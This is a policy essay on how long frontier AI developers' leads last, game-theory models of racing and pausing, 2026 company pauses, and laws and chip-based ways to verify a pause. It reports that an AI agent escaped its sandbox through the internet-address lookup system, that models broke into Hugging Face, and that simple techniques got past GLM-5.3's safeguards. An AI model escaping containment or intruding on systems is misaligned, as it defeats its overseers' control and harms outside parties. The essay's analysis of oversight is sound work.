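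Anthropic accepted on 29 September that its head start was over. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In simulated tests, simple techniques that failed against Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits from this comparison, but AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, supports the broader claim that similarly capable models now exist. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, the open-weight Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better than Mythos Preview.

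Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for only nine weeks. Fable 5 came with filters, according to the company's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Attackers who wanted the same ability without filters had to wait for the open-weight models, unless they could bypass the filters or steal the weights. Defenders therefore had a useful head start of closer to five to seven months.

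### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI found that 21 well-known organisations publicly recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

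The results may not be due to the model alone. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and defenders might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on older models. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in identifying which ones were real and serious. With funding, some of this work could have started before April.

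Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted more attacks on known flaws that people had not yet patched. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI's Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) later tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to load a web page. So defenders with a short lead may do better to speed up their updates than to look for more flaws.

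In late October a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though he also thought the strain on security teams looked like a sign that the system was working. Disclosures are an ambiguous measure because they rise both when defenders do well and when attackers do.

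### What shortens a lead

A developer loses some of its advantage when it announces a success. Suppose a rival could spend $500 million on a training method that would earn $2 billion if it worked. If the rival gives it a 20% chance, the expected return is $400 million and the attempt isn't worth the money. Once the developer shows that the result is possible, the rival may raise its estimate to 80%, which raises the expected return to $1.6 billion. A warning about a dangerous capability has the same effect, so developers can't easily alert governments without also encouraging competitors.

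Published methods then give the rival a starting point. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it left the details of one advance out of its public account of Mythos Preview because they were "research-sensitive". Secrecy has limits, though, because public benchmarks still give everyone a target. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A company that is well behind in general can catch up faster in one dangerous skill by concentrating on it.

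A rival can also copy a model without seeing its weights, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. In April, a White House memorandum argued that such copies look comparable on select benchmarks but fall short of the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. Restricting access makes distillation harder because fewer people can question the model. This protection weakens once any company sells a similar model to the public, as OpenAI did after 16 days.

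If someone steals a model's weights, the developer's lead ends immediately. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, and does not have to train it or know how the developer built it. None of the estimates above account for theft, so they are all too long if a hostile state can steal the leading developer's weights.

### When the weights are public

A developer can monitor, repair or withdraw a model only while requests pass through its own computers. Publishing the weights gives up that control permanently, because downloaded copies keep working even if the developer regrets the release.

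Z.ai saw some of the danger and delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then published them under an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to warn a few software companies, but it is very little time to find a fault in a model that can't be recalled once it is published.

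The copies are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it resembled.

### A four-month repair

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 January that its new model attacks other people's computers when it gets stuck. The developer decides to hold the model back until it is repaired, which will take four months.

If the developer's lead is two months, a rival releases an equally capable model on 1 March. If that model has the same fault, the attacks begin then, when the developer's own repair is only half finished. The developer's restraint has delayed the harm by two months, which it can use to tell the rival how to test for the fault and to warn the companies most likely to be harmed. The delay has some value because the partners who had Mythos Preview recorded much of their surge in flaws within two months. But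 after 1 March the developer will be losing customers to a product that is no safer, and its managers will find it hard to wait another two months.

If the lead is eight months, the developer finishes on 1 May and can sell a corrected model four months before the rival is ready. It has also shown that the repair is possible. But a long lead doesn't by itself protect people from the rival's model, which still arrives on 1 September. That model will have the same fault unless the developer has shared the test and the repair, or someone has made the rival use them.

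In practice, the developer won't know how long its lead is. If it thinks that two months and eight months are equally likely, it has a 50% chance of finishing a four-month repair too late, even though its average lead is five months. More rivals increase the risk, because the lead ends when the first of them catches up. If three rivals each have an independent 20% chance of catching up within four months, the chance that at least one does is about 49%.

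### Yudkowsky's six months and two years

In Yudkowsky's examples in *AGI Ruin*, a careless laboratory catches up with a careful one in six months or two years. For the abilities that anyone has been able to test, two years now looks far too long. Within eight months of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI and Moonshot AI had matched it, and Z.ai had come close. Six months is near the middle of the estimates for open-weight models and is also what Scher and colleagues expected for the nearest Chinese company. This supports the competitive half of Yudkowsky's argument, at least on speed.

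However, his figures were about systems that could kill everyone, and no one has measured a lead at that level. The lead could be longer if the first company to get there uses its AI to speed up its own research, so that its advantage keeps growing. It could also be almost nothing if a spy copies the weights. All the present estimates describe rivals that were racing throughout, and their pace may change if a developer stops.

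If the lead turns out to be about six months, governments won't have the two years that would have been useful for negotiating a treaty. They would have to agree on most of the terms before anyone found the danger.

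## What one developer's restraint does to the others

The leads were all measured while every developer was racing. If one stops, its rivals might ease off because they feel less pressure, hurry to take its place, or carry on as before. Researchers have modelled this choice since at least 2013, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 gave some evidence of how real rivals respond.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores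 0.3, and loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 70%, instead of the 10% it would have been if the first team had won.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

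Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. This is easiest to find when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*, and one lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its system is now more dangerous by ε in those cases. The gain and the loss balance when

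*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*.

With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
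| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of full precautions, because if it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to take fewer and overtake it. If real developers behave like this, leads of a few weeks leave them very little room for safety.

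There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When μ and enmity are both low, the risk can also be lower if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

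### If one team moves first

In this model all the teams choose at once, so none can influence the others by acting first. Letting one team go first changes the result a great deal. Take two teams with μ and enmity both at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. At the equilibrium, each takes 50% of full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team commits to complete safety, and the other sees and believes this, the other can take less risk and still win. Its best reply is to raise its own safety to about 82%. It then wins two races in three, and the total risk falls to about 12%. The committed team does better too, because its chance of a safe victory rises from 25% to 33%.

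This result supports the view that restraint spreads, but it depends heavily on there being only two teams. With five teams, each takes 20% of full precautions. If one drops out, the other four each take 25%, so the risk falls only from 80% to 75%.

It also depends on the rival knowing how dangerous its own shortcuts are. Every team in the model understands the risk and cuts corners only to win, so a team with no competitors would be perfectly safe. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger will behave the same way with or without competition.

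### Later models that disagree

More recent work challenges the conclusion that ignorance is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh, also from 2026, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace, probably because a firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues similarly warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Information may therefore be harmful while everybody is racing but necessary once they try to stop.

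Models also differ on whether fear of a disaster slows developers down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the disaster hurts both sides whoever causes it, so only the fear of being beaten affects each side's decision about whether to move first. Suppose either developer's system would carry a 20% risk of disaster. A developer that stands aside still faces the 20% risk from its rival's system, and also loses the race.

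The cancelling stops if the two sides can lower the risk by both going slowly. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the example of two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction; if the other does, 60%; and if neither rushes, 10%. Your country does better by rushing if it expects the other to rush. If it expects the other to go slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and being in charge afterwards may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

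*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that self-interest can favour a halt. In the main version of its model, a country that races has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, so *W* is the loss from coming second. If two equally capable countries both pause, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. Racing can bring at most 0.85, even to a country certain of winning, so neither has any reason to break the pause if *W* is less than 0.3. Whether this describes real governments depends on how large they think that loss would be. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", which suggests a *W* close to 1.

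Bessent also said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In a stag hunt, such a prediction can be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Carlsmith admits that some developers may rush whatever others do because they think the danger is imaginary, and signalling wouldn't help with them.

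### How likely a rival must be to follow

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rival's reaction. Suppose a careful developer's next system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and its only rival's carries 20%. If both continue, the careful developer finishes first with probability 70%, and the total risk is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

If the careful developer pauses alone, its chance of finishing first drops to 10%, and the total risk rises to 18.5%. Now let *q* be the chance that the pause leads the rival to match the careful developer's 5%. The total risk is then

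18.5 − 13.5*q* per cent.

For a developer that really is much more careful than its rival, pausing is the safer choice only if *q*, the probability that the rival will follow, is above about 67%.

The answer changes once the developer finds something wrong with its own system. Suppose the system carries a 15% risk if it isn't repaired, and a pause would reduce that to 5%. Continuing now then carries a 16.5% risk, and the break-even value of *q* falls to about 15%.

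| Risk of the developer's own system if it continues | Total risk if both continue | *q* needed for a pause to be safer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 10% | 13% | 41% |
| 15% | 16.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | None: pausing is safer anyway |

So a developer's finding about its own system can justify a pause that general worry about AI would not. But the developer has to admit that it is no longer the careful one, which may be the hardest part. If each developer believes it has the 5% system, neither will pause.

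Among other simplifications, the example assumes a pause so long that the developer gives up nearly all its chance of finishing first. If a shorter pause still allowed the repair and lowered that chance only from 70% to 60%, the total risk would be 11%, well below 16.5%, even if the rival ignored the pause. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from dropping out of the race. For a developer with a repairable fault, keeping the pause short may matter more than persuading anyone else to pause.

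A rival may also respond only partially. In the case with the 15% fault, the long pause is worthwhile if the rival reduces its own risk from 20% to just under 18%. Without the fault, the rival would have to halve its risk. The rival's risk may also rise, because Karnofsky fears that some companies would treat a pause as an opportunity. If the rival hurried and its risk rose to 25%, the total would be 23%.

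The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will follow. If each of three rivals had an independent 40% chance of following, the chance that all three would follow is about 6%. The example also covers only the first powerful system, although later ones could cause a catastrophe too. It leaves out the benefits that a pause would delay and how other people might use the extra time.

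Finally, *q* must include only what the pause causes. A rival that would have become more careful anyway would lower the risk whether or not the first developer stopped. This makes *q* hard to estimate from real events.

### What rivals have said

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,386 by the time the paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cited it. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated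 AI development".

The signers asked only for the ability to slow down later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or pause. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The signers also acknowledged that no single company was in a position to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That comes close to saying that *q* is too low for a pause to work. If the race is a stag hunt, however, it helps a great deal for each company to learn that its rivals' leaders would prefer to go slower.

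Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. He believed no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", in a passage reproduced on OpenAI's community forum. According to AInauten's summary of the essay, he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry agreed on shared safety standards.

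The promise to act alone is unusual, and much stronger than the letter. But the words "as needed" leave the decision to OpenAI, so rivals have little to rely on. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing straight towards self-improving superintelligence.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. According to 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, Amodei published an essay the next day calling for the whole industry to pace frontier development. He proposed permanent outside supervisors, capability limits with compulsory checkpoints for American developers, and perhaps limits on computing power.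 Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis, formerly the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called it a step in the right direction. 罗 points out that the calls to slow down came from the leading companies. Those companies would stay ahead if everyone slowed equally.

### What rivals have done

When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Axios summed up the situation at the time by saying that neither company was stopping.

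Anthropic attributed its own pause, which it disclosed about two weeks later, to its July incidents, although the pause looks like a response to OpenAI's example. Other parts of Anthropic's response had begun much earlier. According to Nolan, it started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. Nolan also reports that some people in the industry saw both companies' pauses as a direct result of the letter "Pacing the Frontier". That is doubtful for at least OpenAI's first measures, because OpenAI restricted its most advanced models immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, before the letter appeared.

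There is a stronger case that OpenAI's disclosure had an effect, because it prompted the search that found break-ins by Claude models, and those break-ins helped bring about Anthropic's pause. OpenAI's finding therefore influenced Anthropic through publication, not restraint. Anthropic could act because it had the same kind of fault and knew where to look. If a developer stops work and publishes nothing, its rivals learn only that it has stopped.

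Developers in other countries didn't visibly react. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a week after OpenAI's warning about Astra, but it had presumably trained most of the model before then, so the announcement is weak evidence of how Z.ai would respond to a longer pause. Willison's list of July releases includes Claude Opus 5 and new models from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, but these came out before OpenAI announced any pause.

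OpenAI paused again on 26 September, suspending training, testing and tool use for its newest models. Six days earlier, an agent that was supposed to identify the author of a blog post had escaped its sandbox through the system that looks up internet addresses, and had questioned an outside chatbot. 罗 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to shut the agent down. OpenAI had kept Pachocki's promise to act alone, but only after an escape. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI later said it had paused "at a real competitive cost".

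Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because so much safety work remained. If safety was the real reason, OpenAI made an expensive decision for its sake, but a company can delay selling its shares without slowing its research.

None of the pauses known from 2026 was clearly a response to another developer's pause. This is thin evidence, because the pauses were short and partial, and a rival that expects OpenAI back in two weeks has little reason to respond. But these pauses don't support a *q* anywhere near 67%. A *q* of 15% seems possible between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders say they fear the same thing and whose models have had similar faults. That figure is much harder to believe for every developer that could catch up within six months.

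### The exchange over shared limits

In November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

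Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. But no company can be in breach of the proposal yet because, as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

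Anthropic answered within a week. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which is the same measure on a different scale. He also gave three reasons why the measure would be a poor limit on its own.

Loss measures what a model learns in pre-training but not what reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And companies that could no longer improve their pre-training would put more effort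 into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models.

His objections are strong, and the last is particularly awkward because flawed reinforcement learning seems to have contributed to the incidents that caused the pauses. He suggests also tracking a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but some are much harder to measure, as Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey showed.

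The exchange is mostly talk, but OpenAI did give up something of commercial value without any guarantee that others would follow, and Anthropic, its closest rival, then did the same. This is a small step compared with stopping a training run, but it is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer making a sacrifice and another matching it. It was easy to match because Anthropic already had the figures, could publish them in a day, and could see for itself that OpenAI had gone first.

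Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that such openness is dangerous, because developers that know they are nearly tied have more reason to skimp on safety. That danger is real if the companies only share information. If they also agree on limits, each will need to know how far along the others are.

### Two earlier attempts at restraint

In early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium nuclei could split, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to keep secret any evidence that fission released extra neutrons, because these would make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps a bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and published its measurements in March and April. Szilard and Fermi then published theirs. Within days of the April paper, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

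Biologists were much more successful at collective restraint in 1974. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other involved genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. Researchers around the world appear to have complied until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

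Szilard's request was harder to grant than Berg's. Several groups could make the measurement with ordinary laboratory equipment, and the first to publish would get the credit. War was close, and nobody had authority over physicists in both New York and Paris, so one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Berg's group included people who were doing the experiments themselves, which made the warning more credible. Their request was narrow, and they named the conference that would review it, so nobody had to give up the field. There was also little money in the work yet, and no military was waiting for the results.

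Like the biologists of 1974, the leading AI companies are warning about their own work and have begun to discuss what would let them continue it. Otherwise their situation is closer to Szilard's. Far more money is at stake than in 1974, governments see AI as a military contest, and a developer in another country can publish what the others withhold.

The physicists did eventually keep quiet. In 1940 American journals began to hold back papers on fission. This worked better because a few editors could decide for everyone who wanted to publish there. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The biologists depended heavily on public money, and from 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made its safety rules a condition of its grants. Frontier developers instead get their money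 from investors and customers, who mostly want them to go faster.

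## Whether a finding can bind every developer

Nobody has the power over AI developers that the National Institutes of Health had over biologists, so a limit on every developer would have to come from a law, a contract among companies or a treaty. In each case, the developer that finds the danger has to report it, and an authority has to judge the report and order every developer with a similar system to stop or change it. Inspectors must then check that those developers comply.

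### Laws that require a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give it the power to stop a model.

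Most incidents that count involve harm that has already happened. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's finding in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level would not have counted, because it was a test result. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, dropped the requirement of actual harm but also left out deception.

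A large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks California's SB 53. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can change a framework if they publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't make one developer's finding binding on the others. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a rival whose model has the same fault may never learn of the incident.

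New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also a disclosure law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. California Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a similar ban in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited anyone from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

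### The European power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and requires its provider to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model and, under Article 93, request that the provider reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

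All four steps therefore exist in Europe. The panel's alert doesn't have to originate with the model's developer, so a fault that OpenAI reported could lead the Commission to evaluate a model from Google or Z.ai. But the Commission would have to act on one model at a time, because Article 93 provides for measures against a particular provider, not a general halt. A company could also leave the European market and carry on elsewhere, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

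The Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered the internal research model that broke into Hugging Face. The accompanying Code of Practice fills some of this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. This is close to a duty to pause, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

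### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
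| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | The regulator's approval | To meet the government's safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | CAISI could require them |

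The bills also require disclosure. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the only one of the three with a detailed public history, would have required transparency and incident reports from any developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the Commerce secretary could have issued emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. Such an order could have stopped internal use, which European law mostly does not cover.

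Reporting would still have depended on the developer's honesty. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would see a model themselves before the company used it, which is a better safeguard against a manager who would rather not know whether the model is dangerous.

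The SAFE AI Act would also extend a finding furthest beyond the developer that made it. Under the other two bills, the regulator could use what it learned from one company when judging another's model, but it would still make decisions about individual models. SAFE would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. If one developer found that such research was producing models it couldn't control, CAISI could then restrict the research at every company the law covers.

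The bill's weakness is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) reserves these for a serious and immediate danger. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the standards would begin in September 2028, about 26 months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. An open-weight developer that is seven months behind could catch up with the leader of July 2026 in less than a third of that time.

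The companies' lobbying doesn't always match their warnings. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it already was. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, making a similar complaint about OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states.

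### Agreements among companies

Companies could bind one another by contract without waiting for Congress, as in the coordinated pausing scheme, but competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to hold back their products may well be one. A safety motive may not excuse it. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that judges could not make an exception on the ground that competition might be dangerous.

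A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, and neither does a rival that independently decides to pause too. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, so signing the letter "Pacing the Frontier" was legally much safer than signing a contract to slow down. Irving's proposal, in which one company pauses and resumes if the others don't follow, is harder to classify, because if the others do follow, a court might treat the first pause as an invitation and the later ones as acceptance.

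On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Public support for a policy is weak evidence of a secret deal, especially when all four companies kept releasing models. But even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers wary of meetings with competitors.

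Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can share a test or warn a rival about a fault without agreeing to limit anything. A waiver that covered only discussions would still leave companies exposed to antitrust claims if they agreed to stop training. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

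Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can approve a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of scarce medical equipment. Government officials could attend meetings held under a similar agreement on AI, which would make it harder for the leading companies to use a safety pause to protect their market, but the agreement would still bind only the companies that joined.

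### How inspectors could check a pause

Binding every developer would take agreement among states, and each state would want proof that the others had stopped. Most proposals for verifying this start with chips, because software is easy to copy and hide, but large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in one place or closely connected.

A high-end chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training. At that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 calculations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, while 1,000 would need about a month. Inspectors could therefore ignore very small collections of chips and look for large ones using sales records, electricity use and satellite images.

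Inspectors would then have to check what the chips in a declared data centre were doing. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. A developer would give inspectors the records of its training runs, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the training to see whether it produced the same fingerprints.

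The inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a secret run used 10% of the chips in a data centre, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1%, the chance would fall to 26%, and inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to be 95% sure. Secret runs that use fewer chips are harder to catch, but they are also slower.

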